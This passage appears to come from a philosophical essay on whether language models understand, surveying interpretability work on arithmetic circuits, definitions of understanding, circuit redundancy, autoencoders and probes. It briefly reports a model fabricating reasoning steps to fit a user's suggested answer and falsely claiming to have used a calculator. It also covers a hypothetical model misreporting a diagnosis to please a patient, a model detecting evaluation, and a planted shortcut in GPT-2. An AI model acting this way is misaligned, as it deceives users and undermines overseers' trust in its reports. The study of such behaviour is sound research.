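One of the 28 neurons responds when one number is even and the other is odd, and pushes towards odd answers. By itself, this is a rule of thumb like those Nikankin describes. But the neurons fall into groups, one for each dial, and each group together indicates the sum's position on its dial. For 18 + 4, the dial of 10 points to 2, which fits both 12 and 22, and the dial of 20 rules out 12.

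The model also uses the same neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by moving activations between prompts. Activations from "6 + 8" made the model answer "February" to other questions about months, and activations from the question about August made it complete other sums with 14, or sometimes 114.

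The experiments show that the model adds in base 10 to answer questions about months, rather than counting round the circle on which the months lie in its activations. For some questions that the model got wrong, it had still computed the right sum. Asked for the month twenty months after October, it reached 30 but failed to turn 30 into June. Moving the activations to an addition prompt made it give the correct sum in 63 per cent of such cases.

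This reuse is good evidence that the model has a general ability to add small numbers, but weaker evidence that it understands the calendar, because converting a sum into a month is a separate step, and the one where it often fails. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model makes the conversion, and they studied only one model.

A sceptic can also argue that none of this amounts to understanding addition in general. The studies mostly used numbers that the models read as single tokens, and the models still made mistakes. GPT-J, which Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, got about a fifth of its sums below 100 wrong. Choi would class such a mechanism with the electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length. A model might extend it to longer numbers by writing out its working digit by digit, but it would then need the school method as well.

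### Asking the model how it did it

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the school method correctly, so it has some command of that method. But it had not used the method to get its answer. The researchers drew a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. In their explanation, the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, while its mechanism for adding developed because it improved the model's predictions.

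We often take a person's bad explanation as a sign of poor understanding. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, because the mechanisms that produce an explanation may have little to do with those that produce the answer. A good explanation can also mislead. The model's account of carrying the 1 would have satisfied Turing's oral examiner, but it would have shown only that the model knows a correct method, not whether it used that method.

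The mismatch is more serious when the written steps are supposed to lead to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute internally, and told it the user had got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which makes the result 4. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the steps changed to fit it. For a problem that required the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever answer the user suggested.

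When no answer was suggested, the model claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. However, their method misses so much that it could also have missed a calculation.

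## Definitions that grade understanding by internal structure

Researchers have found features for bridges and diseases inside Claude models, and rules of thumb that together add two-digit numbers. Whether these findings amount to understanding depends on which internal findings should count. Block left that open because he could not define the "richness" his lookup table lacked. Four recent works take up the question, and three of them define understanding as a matter of degree that depends on a system's internal structure.

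### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (*Philosophical Studies*, 2026) define understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers. A model has *conceptual understanding* when it forms a feature that connects the many ways one thing can appear. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* when it learns facts by connecting one feature with another. It has *principled understanding* when it connects many facts through a rule, with a circuit that carries out the rule replacing memorised answers.

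For conceptual understanding, a feature has to respond to a thing in its different forms, and the model has to use the feature. In 2025 researchers found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw an eye. This range is hard to explain by word counts, but it isn't sufficient, because any model that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, as the text itself does. Beckmann and Queloz therefore want evidence from interventions that the feature affects the output. They also consider the view that a concept must be something one can misapply. They think features meet this condition because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argued, training selected them for a function, which they can perform badly.

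State-of-the-world understanding can be fixed or updated. In the simplest fixed case, one weight in an MLP links a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a feature for San Francisco. Completing "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball" only because the words often occur together would not count as understanding. A prompt that describes Jordan without naming him should distinguish the two cases, since a link between features would still work. Othello-GPT is an example of updated understanding, because the board changes with every move. Beckmann and Queloz contrast it with a climate model. A program could pick out jet streams from the model's simulated winds, but no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and nobody would say that the model understands them. They think Othello-GPT is different because simple probes can read the board from its activations, and editing that internal representation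 changes its moves.

Nanda's network, which replaced memorised sums with a rule, has principled understanding. An *induction head*, a circuit that completes repeated patterns, is more general but does not have principled understanding, because it doesn't unite any facts. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text, one attention head marks "Jordan" as the token that followed "Michael". When "Michael" occurs again, a later head copies "Jordan". The circuit works equally well on random strings. A model can have principled understanding without finding new rules after training. Beckmann and Queloz call a rule fixed during training "crystallized" understanding, and call working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples "fluid" understanding.

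Researchers could not find the boundary between the lower two tiers inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz count the link from "cat" to "mammal" as conceptual, because it belongs to the meaning of "cat", and the link from the bridge to San Francisco as factual, because the bridge might have been built elsewhere. But by their own account, MLPs recall both links in the same way. The distinction comes from philosophy, and they acknowledge that philosophers dispute how sharp it is.

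Researchers may also read human categories into features more generally. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "the preeclampsia feature" is several features that researchers grouped under one name. Beckmann and Queloz allow that many features match no human concept. Interventions give some protection, since a wrong name should lead to wrong predictions about what an edit will do. But they are better at exposing concepts that aren't there than at finding unfamiliar ones, such as the board representation that the first linear probes missed in Othello-GPT.

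### Can we do without the word?

Before defining understanding, Queloz and Beckmann ask whether anyone needs the concept to deal with language models. They give the example of a doctor who has an unusual patient and a diagnosis suggested by a model. She might try to avoid the concept by describing the model as a function from text to probabilities. But that description is true whether the diagnosis is good or bad, so it doesn't help her tell which it is.

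Someone who asks a model to diagnose her illness can't rely on test scores alone, because two models may both score 95 per cent while one relies on shortcuts. She can't rely only on past cases that resemble hers either, because which cases resemble hers depends on what is causing the illness, and that is what she is asking the model. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer: whether the diagnosis would change if the causes changed, whether it stays the same when the question is reworded, whether it fits what the model says about the disease's course and treatment, and whether the model has found a rule behind the cases it has seen. Philosophers have proposed each of these as what understanding consists in. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones will bring back the concept of understanding under another name.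 They call this the *reintroduction argument*.

This is a good argument against people who think the question is pointless. I am less sure that the concept it recovers is understanding. The doctor also trusts a blood test on a new patient because chemists know how it works, and nobody says that the test understands blood. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that a blood test is used to answer one question, whereas coherence among answers only matters for a system that answers many. They claim only that the doctor ends up with the concept of understanding or a recognisable descendant of it. That is enough for her purposes, but Searle would say that the descendant is a different concept.

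### A jury with no foreman

Queloz and Beckmann say that many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each of a language model's answers, a condition they call *polyphony*. They compare the model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors each morning. Each panel (a layer) leaves notes (features) on a table (the residual stream) for the next. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, and on the last day the jury gives one verdict.

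The mechanisms can complement each other, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for adding do, or compete. Researchers have found a circuit that evaluates syllogisms by their logical form, and other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible and can outweigh that circuit. When they do, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument that classes apples as institutions than one that classes them as fruit.

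Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, give broader evidence of the mixture. They separated weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text.

The new definition is based on *sound circuitry*. This means features, connections and circuits whose parts correspond to the parts of a task and whose steps use that correspondence, so that they would reliably give correct answers if they determined the model's output. Soundness comes in degrees and is relative to a task and a range of cases. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if four conditions hold, each of which can fail separately.

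| Sound circuitry must be | If not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has nothing suitable to use | Nanda's network early on, when it had only memorised sums |
| Recruited | The circuitry stays inactive | Arithmetic rules in Llama 3 that respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| Recruited correctly | The circuitry works on the wrong input | The taxi model, when it places the taxi at the wrong junction |
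| In control | Worse mechanisms outweigh it | The syllogism circuit |

A wrong answer does not reveal which condition failed. In one study, models made mistakes at balancing brackets because less reliable mechanisms outweighed the more reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent. A model can also answer correctly for a poor reason. GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones partly by the actors' names, and when researchers replaced a name with one associated with the opposite opinion, the classification often changed.

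### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann use the four conditions to grade understanding in two ways. Its *depth* depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is. Its *hold* is how reliably the model recruits that circuitry correctly and how reliably the circuitry then controls the output.

Suppose two models each get 70 out of 100 sums right. The first has a procedure that works for any sum, but other mechanisms override it 30 times, so its understanding is deep but doesn't reliably determine its answers. The second always uses a rule that works only when there is nothing to carry, which is true of 70 of the sums. Its understanding is shallow but reliably determines its answers. Queloz and Beckmann say that it is hard to tell such models apart by behaviour alone. A tester could distinguish these two if she thought to check whether the mistakes all involved carrying, but for a less familiar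 task she might not know what to check.

A model without sound circuitry needs more basic training, whereas one that has it but uses it badly may need only further training in when to use it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 experiment by Venhoff and colleagues on a model trained to reason at length. Its written reasoning broke down into a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the model it was built from already had activation patterns for them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to pick the next move and nudge the original model's activations accordingly, which closed most of the gap between the two models.

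Understanding in this sense does not automatically carry over from one ability to another, such as from explaining addition to adding. Queloz and Beckmann suggest interpreting GPT-4o's failed rhyme in the same way, and think the model did have some understanding. They concede that we can't tell from its answers whether it lacked the circuitry for writing rhymes or failed to use it.

### Two bad inferences from circuits

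If many mechanisms can produce an answer, a model may understand a case even when the sound circuit that researchers have found for the task is idle. Queloz and Beckmann use the term *localisation fallacy* for concluding from the idle circuit that the model doesn't understand, because that conclusion assumes that the model has only one sound way of doing the task. Someone who usually adds on paper may also have a sound way of adding in their head.

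The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is concluding that an answer does not come from understanding because it depends partly on a crude rule of thumb. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough estimate of a sum would be a poor answer by itself, but it is part of a method that gives exact answers.

Both points are correct, but they could excuse too much. A defender can suppose that another circuit is working whenever one is idle, and that any rule of thumb is part of a sound combination. The defender then has to show that the combination is sound. For addition, researchers can check this by measuring how often the estimate is too far off for the last digit to correct it.

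### Trust inside the definition

Queloz and Beckmann use the term "sound circuitry" for whatever inside a model justifies trusting it, and they say that attributing understanding to a model gives some reason to trust its answers. Critics can object that this conflates understanding with trustworthiness, when a model could have one without the other.

Block's table gives only sensible replies for an hour, so it would pass if the test were trustworthiness in that sense. The requirement that internal states mirror the structure of the subject excludes it. The definition therefore depends on this requirement, and trustworthiness is only its usual consequence. Queloz and Beckmann don't discuss the table.

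A skilled liar is the opposite case, since he understands what he lies about. Imagine a model that works out the correct diagnosis but names a milder one to please the patient. If the task is to give the diagnosis, sound circuitry was not in control, so by the definition the model did not understand. That seems wrong, because it knowingly misled the patient. If the task is to please the patient, sound circuitry may well have been in control, but then the model's understanding is no reason to trust it. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, since they say that other evidence can defeat the reason for trust. The doctor then has to assess the model's honesty separately.

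### Understanding in fragments

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn defines understanding for learning systems in general. Under this definition, a system understands some property of a thing if it meets four requirements. It must contain a model of the thing that is good enough for the purpose. The model must track the property without memorising. Fixed rules, which Freeborn calls *bridge principles*, must connect the model's terms to the thing, as when a token stands for a square on the Othello board. The system itself must be able to derive predictions from the model.

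Understanding is deeper when a more compact model covers more cases. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could predict its position for a while. Kepler derived such positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. Memorising is the bottom of the scale, where there is no understanding, and Freeborn gives two signs of it. A memoriser's predictions fail when something irrelevant changes, and its description grows with the number of examples. The signs usually occur together, but Block's lookup table shows only the second, because it replies sensibly however the judge rewords a question.

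In one experiment, Freeborn trained a network with 4,481 parameters on 262,144 points in space, each labelled with a number that was zero on the surface of a ring, negative inside it and positive outside. The surface the network learned had one hole, as a ring should, although nothing in its training mentioned holes. Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property. But a separate program drew the surface and counted the hole, and Freeborn treats that program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the system never derived anything about holes, and the example fails Freeborn's last requirement.

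In another experiment, two versions of a network learned from a few of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted a curve to the planet's position in the sky over time. The other had an elliptical orbit built in and had to find the orbit's measurements. This version estimated the eccentricity (how far the orbit departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and the Martian year at 687.05 days, which is also about right. Freeborn grants that much of the insight came from the people who built in the ellipse.

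Freeborn's broader claim, the *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis*, is that neural networks often do understand, but in fragments that work locally, use variables unlike ours and give each other little support. Getting one sum right was a reason to expect Nanda's network to get the next one right only after it changed its method, because one rule then produced both answers. A shortcut, such as recognising an animal by the background of the photograph, is a harder case. One short rule covers many pictures, so the network isn't memorising, but the rule tracks the wrong regularity and so gives no understanding of the animal.

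Queloz and Beckmann reject the word "fractured" because it suggests that the model has lost a unity it ought to have. They point out that having several routes to an answer can make a model faster and more robust. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects how understanding is graded. For Freeborn, a patchwork falls short of the scientific ideal even when it works, whereas for Queloz and Beckmann it matters only if it makes the circuitry less accurate, less general or less reliably used.

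Freeborn's definition also covers more kinds of system than Queloz and Beckmann's. A bee returning from a flower signals its direction and distance by dancing. Other bees watch several dances, and the colony in effect averages them, though no single bee could do the calculation. Freeborn counts the colony's spatial model as a real case of tacit understanding. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding by features, connections and circuits, which a colony does not have and a future machine might not have either. Their definition is only for AI, so they avoid the chauvinism that Block warned against in his story about the Martians. But "understands" then means one thing for the doctor and another for her model, which makes it difficult to ask which of them understands the disease better.

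Even Freeborn's wider definition may be too narrow. Freeborn says that a physicist who catches a ball must have a mental model of its path. But a fielder might run so that the ball stays at a constant angle in her view. This can bring her to the right place without a model of where the ball will land.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Chen and colleagues distinguish internal and ability-based accounts of understanding, along with possible requirements about history and experience, without defending one definition. Depth means something different in each case. On an internal account, understanding is deeper if the model contains more basic principles, such as Newton's laws instead of Kepler's. On an ability account, it is deeper if the system succeeds in a wider range of cases. If history matters, more direct contact with the thing understood deepens understanding, and if experience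 matters, richer experience does.

Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that internal structure is enough. Suppose an AI therapist has got to know a patient, Alex, and conversations with a different Alex would have left it in the same internal state. We may want to say that it understands the Alex it has met and not the other, although nothing inside it distinguishes the two. They also note that we hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if they commonly misapply it, even if their brain encodes it. The requirement that sound circuitry be in control deals with the second case but not the first.

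One proposal is to choose an account of understanding by purpose. Abilities may matter most for a tool, internal structure for a system that we study to learn about chess or the mind, and history and experience for a companion or therapist. But this lets the maker of a therapy chatbot pick the account on which its product does best, so anyone who claims that a system understands should say which account they are using.

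The table compares the four definitions on the two cases that any such account has to handle. I inferred some of the verdicts on Block's machine from the definitions.

| | What it grades | Evidence needed | Block's machine | A model that answers well by shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckmann and Queloz | Which of the three tiers a mechanism reaches | Features, links and circuits that the model uses | No understanding | None in those answers, though other mechanisms in the model may have some |
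| Queloz and Beckmann | Depth and hold | Sound circuitry that is present, correctly recruited and in control | None, because its entries do not mirror the subject | None, unless the shortcuts combine into something sound |
| Freeborn | How compactly a model captures stable patterns, and how widely its predictions hold | An internal model that survives irrelevant changes | None, because it only memorises | Little or none of the intended property |
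| Chen and colleagues | Depends on the account | Internal structure, abilities, history or experience | None on an internal account; some on an ability account, which can't fault it within the hour | None on an internal account; on an ability account, some until new cases expose it |

An ability account may depend on structure more than the table suggests. Testing whether a model copes with irrelevant changes requires deciding which changes are irrelevant, and that takes a view of how the subject is organised. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this makes the two kinds of account converge in practice.

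### From small networks to large ones

Most of the evidence behind these definitions comes from networks far smaller than today's leading models. Queloz and Beckmann respond to the worry that larger models have more room to memorise by citing evidence that they tend to generalise better. One proposed explanation is that training is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution when there are more directions in which to adjust the weights. Another is that simple solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in a larger model. A third is that a large model has room for circuits for rare tasks, while a small model's capacity goes mostly to common ones.

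Another objection to these definitions is that nobody can trace a large model completely. Their proponents reply that a complete trace is unnecessary, because a claim about one kind of task requires evidence only about that task. Studies of small networks show that transformers can form sound circuits, but not that a particular large model has formed them for a given task or uses them.

The doctor can't inspect the model's activations, so Queloz and Beckmann recommend that she try unusual cases, change details that should and shouldn't matter, and ask related questions. They also hope that developers will one day use *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, to certify that sound circuitry governs particular tasks. Certification for diagnosis would help her only if it covered cases like her patient's, and she can't tell whether it does until she knows what is wrong with him.

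## Rival circuits and misleading probes: is internal evidence more trustworthy?

Queloz and Beckmann hope developers will issue certificates, but these could only be as good as the methods for inspecting a model, which can mislead just as exams can. Someone who accepts the mechanistic criterion as an account of what understanding is still has to ask whether looking inside a model is a better guide to understanding than testing it.

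### How answers mislead

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, taught GPT-2 to judge film reviews by the actors' names. They trained it to classify about 25,000 reviews as favourable or unfavourable, after inserting the name of one of two actors in about 0.3 per cent of them, one always in favourable reviews and the other always in unfavourable ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new reviews, each in three versions. The table shows how often it was right.

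| Review | Original name | Name linked to praise | Name linked to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Unfavourable | 70% | 33% | 87% |

The model was right 77 per cent of the time with the original names, and no one could have detected a shortcut from that score alone. A tester whose reviews always paired each actor with the usual opinion would have seen scores of 97 and 87 per cent and trusted the model even more. When the planted names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that paired a name with the opposite of its usual opinion.

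Swapping names, a behavioural test, also exposed the shortcut, but the researchers knew what to swap because they had planted it. They found a few attention heads in the last two layers that attended to the name and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. With these heads switched off, a misleading name lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points on average instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than a point. The method they built on this finding also detected a shortcut they had not planted, ratings such as "4/10" in the text of a review.

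A model's answers can also make it look less capable than it is. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, had GPT-2 Medium complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Some early attention heads favour the wrong answer, B, because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Another head responds to the repetition of B by lowering B's score, so the model answers C. Removing this circuit made the model's answers worse, while keeping only the circuit preserved them. The circuit also worked when numbers replaced the letters and when the premises were true statements about men and mortality.

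The result was different for "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Removing the circuit still hurt the model's performance, but the circuit alone no longer matched the full model. Replacing the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", should not affect whether the model answers "blond" or "people". It had almost no effect when the argument used letters, but when the argument used words it reduced the right answer's average lead over the wrong one by 0.66 on the model's scoring scale.

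Queloz and Beckmann describe the circuit as outvoted by less reliable mechanisms. Kim and colleagues describe contamination instead, which fits their data better. If other heads had only outvoted a sound circuit, silencing them should have improved the answers about pilots, but the circuit did worse without them. The test was imperfect because the researchers silenced heads by replacing their activity with an average. On either description, someone who saw only the mistakes about pilots would miss a procedure that works on many other arguments.

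A third problem is that the model's training data may include the test. Developers often check for this by searching the training text for matching strings, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) points out that such a search misses simple paraphrases. In one of its examples, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether a reader knows that other people can have false beliefs, but much worse after small changes to the stories. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports increased signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

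### Twenty circuits for one task

To find a circuit, researchers often treat a model as a set of connections between its components and search for a small subset that can do a task with every other connection switched off. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether such searches find the same circuit. In their main task, GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it should prefer "Mary" to "John". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

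The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500. Each circuit alone got every test sentence right, yet they shared only 96 connections. Twenty searches produced circuits that averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together these circuits used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all twenty. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks, including grammar and computer code, overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent.

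So different searches can find different circuits for the task, but the evidence that these circuits are independent of one another is weaker. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 connections, half as many as these two circuits did, and it is very unlikely that any connection would appear in all of twenty random selections. Using only the 11 shared connections, the model got over 90 per cent of the sentences right. When the researchers silenced the first circuit and left everything else running, including 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, the model did no better than guessing. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when both are running.

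The researchers narrowed the 11 connections down to three, which scored 86.7 per cent by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed its accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Searches that had to avoid all three failed on the whole task but succeeded when the researchers divided the sentences by the order of the two names, so the task may really be two. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid explanations, and that it still affects the output. A search over 32,500 connections might also assemble a circuit that can do the task but plays little role when the model runs normally.

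Because of this kind of redundancy, Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring from an idle circuit that a model doesn't understand. Redundancy also complicates ablation, since removing a component may change nothing even though the model was using it. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads take over in the John-and-Mary task when researchers suppress the heads that normally copy the name.

Circuit searches can also fail to distinguish between tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit that researchers found from an even mixture of name sentences and sequences to complete. It scored 0.63 on both tasks, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on the name sentences, where 0 is the score of a model without its normal activity. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*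 (2026), one search method applied to Google's Gemma 2 models returned identical circuits for the name task and for Boolean logic. A search can therefore yield several circuits for one task or the same circuit for two, so the result depends partly on the method.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature may look meaningful even in a network that has never been trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying sparse autoencoders, the tool that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, to Pythia language models of up to about 7 billion weights and to copies with randomised weights. Another language model read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The feature's score measured how well the model could then use that description to tell correctly marked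 examples from wrongly marked ones.

In the largest model, the trained version and the random copies got similar scores. In the smallest models, the trained versions did better. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a token entered the network as fresh noise. This suggests that the random copies' features come from the input vectors. The word "bridge" normally enters a network as the same vector each time, and some trace of it can survive layers of random arithmetic. A feature that responds to that trace is easy to describe.

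However, features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a high average score shows that a model has formed concepts, but not a reason to doubt the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to several languages and to photographs.

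Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders while forcing either their directions or the patterns of when their features were active to stay random or close to random. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 in a test of editing particular facts in a model, compared with 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the units that the model uses.

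They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for the doctor with an unusual patient, because the features that matter in that case may be rare.

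### Probes and mappings that do the work themselves

Jin and Harrasse note that a linear probe can easily separate activations even when the labels are random. If each activation has 1,000 numbers, a probe can generally fit 1,001 prompts perfectly even when a coin toss decides each label. Testing on new prompts catches this, but a powerful probe trained to name each word's part of speech can still do well by learning a list of words with their usual tags and using the activations only to recognise the word.

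In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect when a probe has learned a task itself instead of reading the answers from the model's representations. Each word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can get the tags right in new sentences only by memorising them. Suppose two probes both score 97 per cent on parts of speech, but one scores 70 per cent on the random tags and the other 93. The second probe's result is much weaker evidence about the model, because that probe could have memorised the real tags too.

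A probe that passes this check may still have found a different property from the one the researcher had in mind. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes meant to detect, from a model's activations, whether it takes a statement to be true, and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, such as from statements to their negations. For example, a probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may learn which words belong together, in which case it would also accept "Paris is not in France".

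Interventions are a stronger test than probes, but they depend on how the researcher maps the model's activations to the steps of the procedure they think it follows. For example, a researcher might claim that a network adds two numbers, a and b, when it only stores them. A simple mapping would reveal no sum, but an elaborate one can do the addition itself, by computing a + b from the stored numbers and, when the researcher wants to change the sum, replacing them with a pair that adds up to the new value.

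Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, mappings of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task, even though the models could not do the task. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings. That restriction assumes that models represent things linearly, and it can miss a representation if researchers use the wrong labels, as when linear probes looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

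### Neurons or features?

Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model to study. Many train autoencoders because they think a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

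These claims differ, because a neuron used for bridges in travel writing and for tax law in legal texts would fit Anthropic's finding without having one main function. If either claim holds widely, researchers could avoid some of the trouble with autoencoders, since neurons are parts of the model and a random dictionary of directions is not. The studies of arithmetic in Llama models already worked with neurons, but they also show why a list of neurons would not be enough. The 28 neurons that one model relies on for addition determine a sum only in groups.

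### What each kind of evidence can support

The best argument for internal evidence is that it can distinguish failures that look the same from outside, as it did with the taxi models' wrong turns. A model that gets the argument about blond pilots wrong may have no procedure for such arguments, may have one that other mechanisms interfere with, or may have too little room to compute before it must answer. Queloz and Beckmann include the last possibility among the ways sound circuitry can fail to show in a model's behaviour.

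Internal evidence can also bear on cases that nobody has tested. Someone who knows that certain attention heads react to an actor's name can predict mistakes on new reviews, whereas a score of 77 per cent doesn't show which reviews the model will get wrong.

Researchers test their labels for a model's internal parts by changing those parts and checking whether the output changes as expected, so internal evidence can't fully replace behavioural evidence. But these interventions can also produce behaviour that no prompt could, such as Othello-GPT's moves on boards that can't arise in play.

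A more serious weakness is that most of the detailed circuits come from models about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Kim and colleagues found that the contributions of attention heads became more complex in larger models. Attribution graphs often gave no clear picture even of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so failing to find a mechanism in a leading model is poor evidence that the model has none.

| Claim about a model | Testing its answers | Looking inside |
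|---|---|---|
| It answers questions of this kind correctly | Enough, if the questions are new and varied | Not needed |
| Its answers depend on a certain cue | Enough, if testers think of changing the cue | Can reveal a cue that nobody suspected |
| Its activations carry certain information | Indirect evidence at best | A probe with controls |
| It uses that information | Indirect evidence | An intervention with a simple mapping |
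| It has only one way of doing the task | Cannot show this | Cannot show this, since another search may find a second way |
| It will do well on unfamiliar cases | Weak evidence | Stronger, if a general circuit also controls those answers |
| It lacks the ability | Weak evidence, since the ability may be hidden | Weak evidence, since the search may have missed it |

Agreement between behavioural and internal evidence tells us less when the same error could affect both. In the earlier example of an exam, 570 models with understanding and 240 without it passed. Suppose researchers then inspect all 810 and find what looks like a suitable circuit in 80 per cent of the models with understanding and 20 per cent of the others. Among the 504 models with such a circuit, 456 have understanding, so the share with understanding rises from 70 to about 90 per cent. But if the researchers use the same narrow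 set of prompts as the exam, a shortcut that helped a model pass may also look like a suitable circuit. If 60 per cent of the models without understanding show one, 144 of them remain and the share with understanding is only 76 per cent.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gathered behavioural and internal evidence about syllogisms in ten models much larger than GPT-2. A version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights recognised every valid argument whose conclusion was true, but only 61 per cent of the valid ones whose conclusion was false. Inside the models, the direction that separated "valid" from "invalid" was similar to the one that separated "true" from "false", and adding the direction for truth could change a model's verdict on an argument's validity. The more alike the two directions were in a model, the more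 plausibility tended to bias its verdicts, and edits that made the directions less alike reduced the bias.

Here the behaviour establishes the bias, and the interventions identify a cause of it that the wrong answers alone could not have shown. However, when the Qwen model reasoned step by step before answering, it recognised 93 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions, up from 61 per cent without such reasoning. Yet in the two models that the researchers examined most closely, the similarity between the directions stayed between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 would mean identical) with or without step-by-step reasoning. So the overlap can't be the whole cause of the bias, and the researchers could see this only because they had also measured the answers.
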